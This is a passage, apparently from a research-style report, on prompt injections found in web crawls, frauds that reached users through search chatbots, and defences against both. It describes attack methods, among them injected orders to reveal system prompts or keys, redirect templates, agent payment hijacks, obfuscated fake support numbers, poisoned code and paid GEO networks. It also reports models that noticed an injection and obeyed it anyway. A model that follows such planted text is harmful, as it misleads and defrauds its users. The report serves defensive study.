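| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not copy this page or train a model on it |
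| Identify automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Put a telltale phrase in a job application |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product, cite this page or write a good review |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the operator's instructions or secret keys |

Many of the people who write these instructions are defending their own pages against AI companies. In 2,141 of the injections, they tell AI systems to leave personal information alone.

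The attempts to improve a reputation are closer to fraud. They include 1,040 that promote content or products, on only 35 hosts. They also include 542 that demand that the AI system cite the page as a source, some of which may also be among the 1,040. All but one of the 542 appear to come from a single website whose instructions tell AI systems to trust no other source on its subject. The count does not separate dishonest sellers from honest ones, and one published example only asks for a good review of an Excel tutorial.

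### The 13 attempts to extract data

Nine of the 13 ask the model to reveal its system prompt, and the other four ask it to leak secrets. Neither label obviously covers an instruction to ask the user for a name or card number. The paper prints four examples, and all of them ask the AI system for something it already has. One asks for API keys, the passwords that programs use to access online services. Another asks for a copy of the model's "prompt data" by email, along with a limerick about cheese. The copy could include the user's question, but a search chatbot that can't send email couldn't deliver it.

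Google published a similar scan of Common Crawl in April 2026 and also found few attempts to steal data. One was an instruction to email a computer's password file, login keys and internet address, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. It targeted the machine running the AI system and didn't require anyone to answer a question. Google thought whoever wrote it was experimenting. The company found no significant use of the data-stealing methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

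The 2023 Bing Chat attack, in which a web page made the chatbot ask for the user's name, has therefore not become common on the pages these researchers could search. If criminals had copied it widely using the usual wording, the phrase search should have found at least a few examples.

### One website that sends users elsewhere

One template tells the AI system to send the user to a different website and then stop, which is what a fraudster with a phishing page would want. It appears 1,262 times, about 8% of all instances, spread over 359 pages on a single host.

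Counting by host therefore gives a very different result, with one host in 2,042 trying this. Khodayari and colleagues withheld the websites' names to avoid singling out their owners, so readers can't check where users would end up. The destination could be a scam, a business rival's joke or the owner's new address.

The researchers found 363 templates across the whole collection, and 54 of them account for 95% of the instances. A site owner who adds one line to a header can put it on thousands of pages, so a large number of instances may result from very few decisions.

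### Why page format changes whether a model obeys

To test whether these instructions work, the researchers chose 100 differently worded injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read every response and recorded whether the model had followed the injected instruction.

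The three small models were LFM-2 2.6B, Qwen3.5 0.8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The larger open models were Qwen3.5 (9B, 27B and 35B), Step-3.5-Flash, Mistral Small 24B, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B. The two closed models were GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini. The trials are undated, but other studies were already testing GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by September 2026.

| What the model received | Obeyed the injection | Gave no usable answer |
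|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all page code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's full code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The full code with the response headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The small models followed the hidden instructions most often, in 8.0% of plain-text trials, compared with 2.4–3.4% for the other groups. GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 mini together did so in five of 800 trials across all formats.

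Removing a web page's code also removes the signs that its author hid some of the text. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) illustrates this with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. A text extractor dropped two of them, one in a comment and one in an image description. The other four came through as ordinary sentences, although three of them were invisible to visitors. Visitors saw that the service cost £52, but the extracted text also contained an instruction to say it was free.

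A model given a page's full code can detect that a sentence is inside a comment or has a type size of zero, which is a reason to treat the sentence as suspect. A snapshot of the displayed page can also help, because it may leave out some of the hidden text.

Part of the apparent benefit came from models failing at the task. Full page code is long, and some models ran out of room for it, so they neither obeyed the injection nor wrote a summary. Leaving out those failures raises the rates only slightly:

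Full code: 1.1 / (100 − 20.3) ≈ 1.4%

Full code with headers: 0.2 / (100 − 25.8) ≈ 0.3%

This correction is rough because small models were both the most sensitive to long inputs and the most likely to obey. The snapshots are better evidence because they caused few failures and still had a much lower rate than plain text.

The plain-text rate may be too low for text that a model reads. Removing the code also removes headers and most comments, so some of the 100 injections probably never reached the models in that format. Plain text matters most here because search chatbots commonly use it.

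Even so, the trials are weak evidence about a user's risk of fraud. Most real injections are requests for something conspicuous, such as random numbers, which a user expecting a summary will notice. None of the 13 data requests was a demand for a phone number, so the trials didn't test whether these models would demand one. In laboratory tests where the goal was fraud, hidden instructions had little success against most 2026 models.

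A model can flag a planted instruction and still follow it. This happened in six trials, for example when the model switched to German.

### What a phrase search misses

The researchers call their total a lower bound because their search phrases were in English and did not cover disguised spellings, and the software did not read text inside images. They also report that 99% of the injections are meant to replace the model's task outright, and conclude that the people who write them rely on direct orders instead of subtle persuasion. But the search was designed to find direct orders, so it could hardly have produced a different result.

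A phrase search can miss a polite request, which might contain none of the phrases. Google also searched for wording such as "if you are an AI" and found website owners asking AI systems to add useful context to their summaries. Google considers these requests harmless but notes that the same kind of request could send users to another website. A phrase search would also miss fabricated evidence, and VortexPIA would be hard to find because its false premise works without telling the model to disregard anything.

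A phrase search also can't find a page that the attacker shows only to a particular chatbot. The security company JFrog published a technique for this in August 2025 under the name "parallel-poisoned web", according to webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026). The attack on Claude that extracted personal details used such pages, so Common Crawl's software would have received an ordinary page from the same address.

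Some websites already sort their visitors this way. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, and 136 of them had classed Common Crawl's software as one. This suggests that Common Crawl's archive might catch a page aimed at all AI bots, but not one aimed at a single product. It doesn't show that the sites served the software different text.

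Common Crawl also leaves out most of Facebook, X and LinkedIn because it skips pages that require a login or forbid automated copying. Google has said it will study social media separately.

### Why Unit 42 found more crime

The strongest claims about criminal use come from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Fooling AI Agents*, which Unit 42 published in March 2026, says that attackers are using indirect prompt injection and describes 12 cases in detail.

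Several are clearly meant to get money. One website's instructions were written to make an AI agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another's to make it buy running shoes. A page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount tried 24 times to make an automated advertising reviewer treat the advert as already approved. These attacks need an AI system that can pay for or approve something, which an ordinary search chatbot can't do.

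Two cases are closer to the harms a search chatbot could cause. A phishing site imitating a well-known betting company had a line at the foot of the page calling it the only trustworthy site for Indian customers. That line is as much fabricated evidence as an instruction. In the other case, a personal website contained an instruction for an AI system working for a company to provide the company's contact data. Unit 42 rated this as critical, but the target was a company's data, and the AI system did not have to question anyone.

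The proportions in the two collections also look very different. Attempts to destroy data make up 14.2% of the purposes that Unit 42 recorded. In the survey by Khodayari and colleagues, the nearest category, orders to run harmful commands, has 157 instances, or about 1%. Unit 42 drew its cases from data collected by its security products, which may well contain a larger share of malicious sites than Common Crawl, since Common Crawl gathers pages without looking for threats. Unit 42 also doesn't say how many pages it examined, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how common such pages are on the web.

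The two teams also report different rates of visible injections. Unit 42 found that 37.8% were in plain view, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 of 15,387, or 1.5%. Much of the gap arises because half of the injections Khodayari and colleagues collected were in response headers, which are not on Unit 42's list of delivery methods. The teams also define visibility differently. Unit 42 counted the betting site's line as visible because a visitor could read it at the bottom of the page, but the other team's test might have classed it as outside the window.

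Unit 42 ranks cases by the harm they would do if they worked. It knew of no confirmed case of the trick on the military-glasses page succeeding against a real advertising reviewer. Google judged most of what it found to be pranks and experiments by individual website owners. Despite their difference in tone, the reports agree that malicious instructions exist on real websites, that most are crude, and that there is little evidence they have worked.

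### Is the number growing?

Google repeated its scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no counts, so the increase could be small, such as from 25 cases to 33. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of one page in 124,000.

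Many of the instructions are also old. Khodayari and colleagues checked earlier copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection.

Later searches of places where website owners address AI systems directly have found few attacks. Andrews, who works for the security company Signals Corps, examined the headers of 217 million page responses from September 2026. She found 7,959 sites with a header meant for AI systems. On nearly all of them, the header pointed to another resource, such as an llms.txt file, where the owner describes the site for AI systems. Only 30 sites had an injection attempt, and 22 of those attempts were pranks.

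Signals Corps then read the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* covers 584,107 of these files from July 2026, and ten matched its strictest test for injected instructions, according to Search Engine Journal. Both rates are roughly one in 57,000. But few AI systems seem to request these files, so criminals have little reason to use them.

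In October 2026 Andrews also tested whether Claude would follow instructions in headers. The Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, running in the programming tool Claude Code, detected her test headers but did not act on them by default. When the user asked them to follow the website's directions, they acted on the headers in seven of nine runs. A user who asks a chatbot to "follow the steps on this page" may therefore give a stranger's text more authority than they intended.

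Reports from the summer of 2026 suggest that criminals are becoming more interested in systems that can spend money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools to use against AI agents. If an agent has access to a wallet, criminals can take the money directly, without persuading a user to type in a card number.

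## Which frauds have reached people through search chatbots?

Few of the hidden instructions on real websites aim at fraud, but chatbots' answers have led people to false phone numbers, copies of online shops and a piece of fraudulent code. Two victims have reported the amounts involved. A developer lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency in November 2024, and an American booking a cruise shuttle agreed to pay an impostor $768 in 2025. In the larger cases since then, security companies discovered the false numbers or shops, and the published accounts don't identify anyone who paid.

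| Case | What appeared in an answer | Sign that someone made the content for chatbots | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, November 2024 | Code that sent a wallet's secret key to a fake service | None | About $2,500, by the victim's own account |
| Cruise passenger, 2025 | A false Royal Caribbean number | None | Agreed to pay $768; got later card charges reversed |
| Airline numbers, December 2025 | False Emirates and British Airways numbers | Text laid out as questions and answers | No amount given |
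| Copied shops, June 2026 | Links to imitations of Russell & Bromley and Dunelm | None beyond the copies themselves | No amount given |
| Dark Sourcery, September 2026 | False numbers for airlines, travel sites and banks | Numbers written with emojis and unusual characters | No amount given |

### A false number for a cruise line

Alex Rivlin needed a shuttle to his cruise ship in Venice and could not find a phone number in Royal Caribbean's app, so he searched Google. According to The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), he called a number that Google had highlighted in an AI Overview.

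The man who answered knew what the shuttles cost and where they picked people up. When Rivlin questioned some of the fees, the man explained them persuasively and offered to waive the shuttle fees. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details. He became suspicious when he saw an unfamiliar company name on the charge, and two bogus charges the next day convinced him it was a scam. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed. The article doesn't say whether the reversed charges included the $768, so he may have lost that amount or nothing.

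The Post's reporter and Mike Blumenthal, who studies how consumers search, then found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for two other cruise lines, Disney and Princess. A web forum also linked the number to several cruise lines. This fits the usual method, in which criminals post a number on review sites and message boards until a search engine treats it as genuine.

Nobody has shown that the people behind this number were targeting chatbots. Blumenthal said the techniques were 30 years old. Impostor numbers appeared in ordinary Google results long before AI Overviews, and Rivlin might have found the same forum post in a list of links. The wording of his search also favoured obscure pages. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* reports that he typed "royal caribbean customer service phone number 24 hours usa", a phrase that a spammer has more reason than a cruise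 line to put on a website.

Google told the Post that its AI Overviews and search results direct people to official information for common searches. It said it had "taken action" on several of the false numbers and was working on rarer searches. OpenAI said that many of the pages ChatGPT had cited seemed to be gone, and that its answers can take time to update after a website removes abusive content.

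Android Central describes a similar call in India. Someone looking for support from Swiggy Instamart, a grocery delivery service, reached a person who asked them to share their screen and accept a payment request. The service offers support only by chat, so any phone number a search chatbot gave for it would be wrong, and users would find no correct number on an official page to compare it with.

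A chatbot can also confirm a scammer's number as genuine when nobody has planted text for it to find. Willison (2024) discusses a man who found a suspicious Facebook support number through Google and asked Meta's chatbot whether it was real. The chatbot replied that the number was legitimate and listed by Meta, which Willison calls a "total hallucination". The man had checked before calling, as safety advice usually recommends, but the chatbot could not verify the number.

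### Airline numbers on government and university sites

In December 2025 the security company Aurascape reported what it believed was the first real campaign to make AI systems recommend false airline phone numbers. Its researchers asked an AI assistant for the official Emirates reservations number and received the number of a scam call centre. When they asked about booking a British Airways flight, the assistant gave the same number and described it as commonly used. Google's AI Overview gave several false Emirates numbers, with instructions for booking.

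The researchers traced the numbers to PDFs and web pages that attackers had uploaded to hacked government and university sites. The attackers had also filled YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews with airline names, the words "customer care" and the same numbers. Even when an assistant gave the airline's real number, it sometimes drew on pages that also contained a false one.

Aurascape infers that the attackers were optimising for AI answers, partly because much of the text was simple questions and answers that a model can easily quote. That layout is weak evidence of intent, because it also suits ordinary search engines that show a short answer above their results. Hacking a reputable site to advertise on it is also an old method, and researchers were already studying 11,131 domains with injected advertising in 2016. Whatever the attackers intended, Aurascape did observe AI systems repeating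 the numbers. Aurascape sells security products for companies that use AI, and it names no victims in its announcement.

Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes a larger investigation that followed in September 2026. Researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz used their detection system to find active campaigns against 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo. Vigilance Security calls the pattern Dark Sourcery. Thousands of new posts appeared each day on government and academic websites and on social media. Even after a post was removed, a chatbot could still find the number in an archived copy.

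Someone who asked about cancelling a flight or a branch's opening hours could receive one of these numbers. The call centre sounded professional and offered to do what the caller wanted, but at prices far above the official ones. This harm differs from card theft because a caller whose flight is actually changed may never discover that the airline would have charged less, and so would have no reason to report a fraud.

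The posts disguised phone numbers with emojis and special Unicode characters, such as lookalikes of ordinary digits. According to Globes, this gets the numbers past filters while AI systems can still read them. The disguise is the best sign in any of these cases that someone was thinking about language models, since it makes a number harder to find with an ordinary keyword search. But it would be just as useful to a spammer who only wanted to get past a social network's filter. The figure of 374 counts the brands that the campaigns targeted. It doesn't show how many of those brands a chatbot gave a false number for, or how many people called.

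Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its programme that pays people to report security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next, but that reason would apply to almost any false answer from a language model. Most of the affected companies that the researchers contacted said that nobody had broken into their systems, so the problem was not theirs to fix. Each reply makes sense within a procedure designed for software flaws, but together they leave nobody responsible for the number the caller dialled.

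### The shop that no longer had a website

In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT's shopping results included links to fake websites imitating two British retailers, the shoe and bag seller Russell & Bromley and the home furnishings chain Dunelm. According to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), someone who asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags might get a list of styles, prices and links, some of which led to the fake sites. The sites took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. They offered discounts of up to 80%, and their addresses added words such as "official" or "London" to the brand's name.

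Russell & Bromley had gone into administration, a British insolvency procedure, in January 2026, and the clothing chain Next had absorbed it. Anna Jones of Ask Silver noted that the brand no longer had an official website, although customers would probably keep looking for one. This helps an impostor because there is no genuine site to rank above the copy or for a chatbot to compare it with. Shoppers who have heard about the insolvency may also find a huge clearance discount plausible and expect the web address to have changed. The old company has no staff left to search for imitations, unless the new owner takes on that work.

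Landymore reports that Podqi's shopping test in September also turned up sites posing as retailers that had closed, so this was not limited to one brand. But closures can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT also linked to a copy of Dunelm's website when Dunelm was still trading and had its own website and app.

Jones thought the model behind ChatGPT might have been "poisoned", meaning that someone had put misleading material into the data it relies on. She may have meant training data, but ChatGPT more likely found the shops by searching the web, because its shopping results depend on current pages and Russell & Bromley's insolvency was only five months old. The copies are also not evidence that the criminals designed them for a chatbot, because a convincing design and an 80% discount work equally well on someone who arrives from an advertisement or a search engine.

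Ask Silver saw fake shops in ChatGPT's answers but inferred how they got there. TechSpot describes what happens to people who order from such sites, but does not describe a particular customer whom ChatGPT sent to one. Dunelm advised customers to use only its official website or app, and said it acts against fraudulent sites. Louise Baxter, who leads the scams team at National Trading Standards, a British consumer protection body, called the results "worrying".

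### Code that sent away the key to a wallet

The link between the chatbot's answer and the theft is clearer in the $2,500 case than in any of the cases involving shops or phone numbers, but the chatbot may not have searched the web. The victim, who posts on X as r_ocky.eth, asked ChatGPT to write a program for trading on pump.fun, a website where people create and trade cryptocurrencies on the Solana network. According to ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site that examined his screenshot, the program sent his private key to a phishing service posing as an API (a service that other programs can call).

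A private key is the secret that controls a cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever has it can move everything in the wallet, and no bank can reverse the transfer. In this case, the thief emptied the wallet within 30 minutes. The key doesn't normally need to leave its owner's computer, because a program there can use it to approve a transaction and send only the approved transaction to the network. An experienced developer would therefore see a request to send the key as a warning sign, just as a bank customer would if asked for their card PIN.

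In heise online's *ChatGPT*, the victim accepts part of the blame because he was in a hurry and used his main wallet for the program. The same mistake with a separate wallet holding a few dollars would have cost him almost nothing.

Accounts differ on where ChatGPT got the address. Luo and colleagues attribute the loss to ChatGPT Search, which OpenAI had released the previous month. CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* reports that Yu Xian, the founder of the security firm SlowMist, used the case to warn about harmful code in training data. If he is right, the address was already in the model and no search chatbot was involved. Either explanation fits the timing, and a screenshot of the finished code can't show which is correct.

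A service that takes private keys and empties wallets is meant to steal, but how people reached it is less clear. It is not known whether its owners wrote their instructions for language models or for careless programmers. In a later experiment by Luo and colleagues, eight models on Perplexity repeated code that sent away a private key, which shows that people could at least have reached the service through a search chatbot.

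The claim of a loss is based on the victim's own report. According to Techzine, a Microsoft security specialist later described the case too. Techzine adds that OpenAI did not answer The Guardian's questions for its reporting on the safety of ChatGPT's search tool.

### Norton's warning about ghost stores

In late 2026, Norton, which sells antivirus software, explained how fake shops get into chatbots' answers. Jakub Kroustek, a research director at Gen Threat Labs, which belongs to Norton's parent company, was discussing sites such as ghost stores, online shops that pose as established local businesses, when he said, "Nobody has to trick the chatbot, it recommends the site on its ...". Stark (2026), in *AI chatbots might direct you to ghost store scams*, reports that the lab had seen a 54% increase in malicious content served to chatbots and considered both ChatGPT and Claude at risk.

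A percentage increase doesn't measure how many people saw such content. More people were also using chatbots to search, which would raise the number of bad links even if the rate per answer stayed the same.

Stark, a journalist, tried the chatbot query behind one of Norton's examples and could not get the same fake shop. Repeated attempts produced at least one invented result and at least one shop that looked like a ghost store. Similar Google searches did not find quite the same pages, although one without a location initially found at least one of them. This informal test is a rare attempt to put a similar question to a chatbot and an ordinary search engine. It suggests that their results overlap and that the chatbot's were somewhat worse on that occasion.

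Kroustek's explanation fits most of the recorded cases. If a chatbot recommends an ordinary fake shop that it happens to find, the criminal behind it gains AI users as customers without doing anything new.

### A paid network that mostly sold ordinary products

Organised groups publish content for search chatbots, and the most detailed study of one found that it was doing marketing. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) began by paying a Chinese GEO company to publish two articles about a company that did not exist. The articles appeared through accounts on two platforms. The researchers listed the other businesses these accounts promoted, then searched for those names to find more accounts, which led to more names.

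The researchers counted an account as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and met at least one of three conditions: it promoted several clients, shared titles with another account promoting the same client, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They found 3,755 such accounts on Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai. The 1,985 they analysed had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles.

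These accounts had few followers (the median on Bilibili was nine), although many posed as news outlets or experts. The network relied on search engines and chatbots to find its articles. By 2025, most were ranked lists with the client at the top. One campaign for a bicycle brand involved 188 accounts and 1,185 articles, many of which called the brand the "king" of a supposed traditional hierarchy of bicycle makers. Baidu's Wenxin assistant repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. Google's AI Overview instead named an established rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion.

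Of the articles promoting the network's lesser-known clients, 96% were for ordinary goods and services, such as household products, beauty treatments and exam courses. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found mostly gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies. Selling a real dehumidifier through a biased list isn't fraud in the sense of taking payment and sending nothing, but it may still be illegal, because Chinese law requires advertisements to be identifiable as such. It can also do harm when the product is a liver pill or a stock-tipping service.

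Tang and colleagues' evidence of actual fraud was in 335 accounts that they excluded because these belonged to a different operation. The account titles mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines. These accounts resemble the false airline numbers far more than the bicycle campaign does, and they suggest that organised phone scams use the same kinds of platform. The researchers did not measure how often chatbots repeated the hotlines.

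Between 13 and 24 October 2026, the team asked nine search chatbots for recommendations in product categories that the network targeted. Five were Chinese products (Wenxin, Metaso, 360 AI Search, Yuanbao and DeepSeek), and the others were Gemini, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The team accessed Gemini and ChatGPT through APIs, using older models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini). Accounts in the network had written about 71 (4.5%) of the 1,580 cited pages that the team could retrieve. Counting every page that mentions the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage.

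On 25 October, the researchers asked about 14 more clients and compared each with a leading brand in its category. Eight of the chatbots named the client in 52% of 334 answers and the leading brand in 68%. With only 14 questions, the gap could be due to chance. Clients that had published more articles were no more likely to appear, so paying for more articles did not seem to help. Some clients were well enough known to appear anyway, so these figures can't show what effect the articles had.

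The rule for identifying accounts is less reliable than it looks. In a hand-checked sample of 72 Bilibili accounts, 60 of the 65 accounts that the rule accepted did belong to the network:

60 / 65 ≈ 92%

But 65 of the 72 accounts in the sample belonged to it in the first place, so a rule that accepted every account would have scored almost as well:

65 / 72 ≈ 90%

The overall size of the network is uncertain because the sample contained only seven ordinary accounts, and the rule wrongly accepted five of them. The evidence of coordination is stronger. For 98 of 175 lesser-known clients, Bilibili accounts posted about the same client in the same weeks more often than chance would explain.

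Public exposure changed the network's methods but did not stop it. In March 2026 China's state broadcaster showed a GEO service getting chatbots to recommend a product that did not exist. The share of the core Bilibili accounts' promotional articles with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall. A fraudster could presumably hire or copy such a GEO service.

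### Why the losses don't add up to a total

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. According to its entry on false support numbers, *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), victims reported financial losses and unauthorised charges. This text, which an AI system wrote from news coverage, contains no total. The Washington Post and Globes also cite no figure from police, regulators or consumer bodies, and Baxter gave no count of victims when commenting on the copied shops.

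The two amounts that victims reported total $3,268, part of which Rivlin may have recovered. This total doesn't show the real scale of the fraud, because it includes only people who worked out what had happened and said so publicly. Someone who reports a fake shop to the police may remember the shop's name but not how they found it. An official count would require asking victims whether the link or phone number came from an AI answer. Even then, Rivlin's case would be hard to classify, because he believed he was just searching Google.

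## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A chatbot's operator can act on a fraudulent page before the model reads it, while the model writes, or after the answer is finished. Any of these defences will also catch some honest pages, so each should be measured by both how much fraud it stops and how much useful material it blocks. Image and link checks keep private data from leaving a conversation, but they don't stop a false recommendation.

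### Blocking sites that anyone can write on

The simplest defence is never to show the model user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues, the Cornell team that planted recommendations in search results from sites such as Reddit, tried this with the deep-research agent Co-STORM. They ran their 176 questions with and without a block on eight sites. Blocking a site stops any attack that depends on it, so the experiment measured only the drawbacks of blocking.

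The researchers conclude that blocking makes the reports worse, but the decline they measured was small. A language model scored the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Co-STORM read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, because it did not search for replacements. The researchers doubt that the score captures the whole loss, since it mostly reflects how well the model writes. A person who wants to cancel an internet contract may learn more from someone who has just done it than from the company's help page, and blocking removes that advice along with the planted comment.

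A block also doesn't cover public sites missing from the list or hacked sites of other kinds. Some of the false airline numbers found in 2025 were on hacked government and university websites. It doesn't cover a fake shop on its own domain either, because the shop contains no user-generated content.

### Looking for manipulated text

An operator could instead keep these sites and screen each text for signs of manipulation. Asking a language model to judge every retrieved page would increase the three Cornell agents' model calls by 33–61%. Screening only user-generated content would increase them by 7–11%.

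A method that needs less computing power uses perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Some older attacks added computer-optimised strings of near-gibberish, which have very high perplexity. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones of the same length. The planted text made the snippets easier to predict, so a filter that removed strange-looking text would have thrown out real Reddit comments and kept the advertisements. Reversing the filter would not have helped much, because the best of three such measures scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

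The Cornell team also tested whether a manipulated report stands out from a clean one. By one measure, manipulated reports scored 0.86–0.89 for similarity to the clean report on the same question, while pairs of clean reports on the same topic scored 0.72–0.80. The clean pairs answered different questions, so the comparison is uneven. Still, a planted recommendation may change only a sentence or two, and an operator has no clean version to compare the report with.

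A language model that assesses meaning does better. *GEO-Bench* tests 15 ways of editing a product description to raise its rank, using 729 products and other items. Qwen2.5-14B judged whether each description was written to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. The researchers set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions, and compared it with a filter that searches for promotional words and phrases such as "top choice". This table shows the results for some of the editing methods when Llama 3.1 8B did the ranking.

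| Edit to the description | Moved the item to first place | Flagged by the judge | Flagged by the word filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Optimised gibberish (StealthRank) | 10% | 100% | 54% |
| Added quotations | 15% | 76% | 40% |
| Added statistics | 10% | 74% | 19% |
| More authoritative tone | 9% | 10% | 31% |
| Several improvements at once | 22% | 31% | 74% |
| Repeated trial and error, text by Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 60% | 44% |
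| Repeated trial and error, text by Qwen2.5-14B | 22% | 22% | 43% |

The judge missed most of the texts in the last row, possibly because the same model that judged them had written them. Using both filters removes more of the manipulation because they catch different edits, but together they flag 10% of honest descriptions. Even with both, the trial-and-error texts by Qwen kept nearly half of their average gain in rank. None of the attackers tried to fool the judge, and one that did would probably do better.

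The false alarm rate also varies with the product catalogue. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of descriptions in four of the catalogues wrongly flagged 43% in the fifth. An operator who set the threshold using descriptions of electronics, for example, could remove a large share of honest pages about other products.

### Ranking suspicious pages lower

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, describe GEO Defender, a defence that demotes doubtful pages instead of deleting them. A chatbot's search often returns more pages than the model will read, so a small model called a reranker chooses among them. The researchers trained a reranker to prefer original pages over versions rewritten to attract citations. They also gave the chatbot's own model a written guide to using sources, which another model had compiled by comparing answers that avoided the rewritten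 page with answers that did not.

The test of GEO Defender used 616 sets of ten pages, each containing one rewritten page. The reranker selected five pages from each set to pass to the model. An attack counted as successful if the answer used the rewritten page as a source. Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, GEO Defender cut the average success rate from 50.3% to 6.2%. The models' use of the other pages rose slightly, from 88% to 94% of its level when no page was rewritten. The defence also worked against four rewriting methods that were not in its training examples. A perplexity filter made almost no difference, with a success rate of 50.0%.

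These are the best results for any filter on manipulated pages, but the pages were unusual because the rewriting kept the original facts and only made their presentation more persuasive. The test therefore doesn't show how well GEO Defender would handle an invented award or a false support number. An honest business that added statistics and clear headings could also lose its place, since the reranker responds to presentation, whatever the reason for it. Unaltered pages would also have served as sources in some answers, so a rate of 6.2% may mean that the rewritten pages did worse than the originals would have.

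On GPT-5.5, the reranker alone, which keeps doubtful pages away from the model, reduced the attack success rate to 10.1% and hardly affected the use of other pages. The written guide alone, which tells the model to be wary of doubtful pages, reduced the success rate to 10.4%, but it also reduced the use of other pages to 78%.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

When a page gets through, the model's response to any instructions on it depends on how the model was trained. Developers give a model tasks in which a web page, email or file contains a planted order, and reward it for completing the user's task without obeying that order. A model trained on a fixed set of examples would learn to recognise only those attacks, so developers keep producing new examples.

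OpenAI uses a model called GPT-Red to attack its public models during training. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes how the target model responds and tries again. This is closer to real conditions than a fixed list of injections, because an attacker on the web also revises a page after seeing the chatbot's answer. OpenAI spent as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs (the training that follows a model's initial learning from text).

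The laboratories' published rates have become low, but they measure different things:

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen, one attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's injection test, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
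| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by GPT-Red | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions in web pages, emails, files and similar material | 3.77% |

The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 report on the model, show how much the number of attempts matters. The setting matters too, since the same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. The later Claude results come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but a true success rate of up to about 2.3% could also produce it by chance.

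TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6. Indirect attacks, in which the malicious text is in a page the chatbot retrieves, succeeded in 3.77% of tests. That is about 75 times the rate for direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious text. The indirect rate is the relevant one for someone who asks an ordinary question. Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, had indirect rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. These rates don't measure a particular user's chance of meeting a successful attack, because every test case contained an attack.

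Newer models have improved further. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an outside test of indirect injection. Neither statement includes an attack success rate.

This training teaches models to ignore planted instructions, so it does much less against fabricated evidence, which contains none. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had low attack success rates in the injection tests but often recommended invented brands in the shopping test by Bi and colleagues.

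### Warning the model about bad sources

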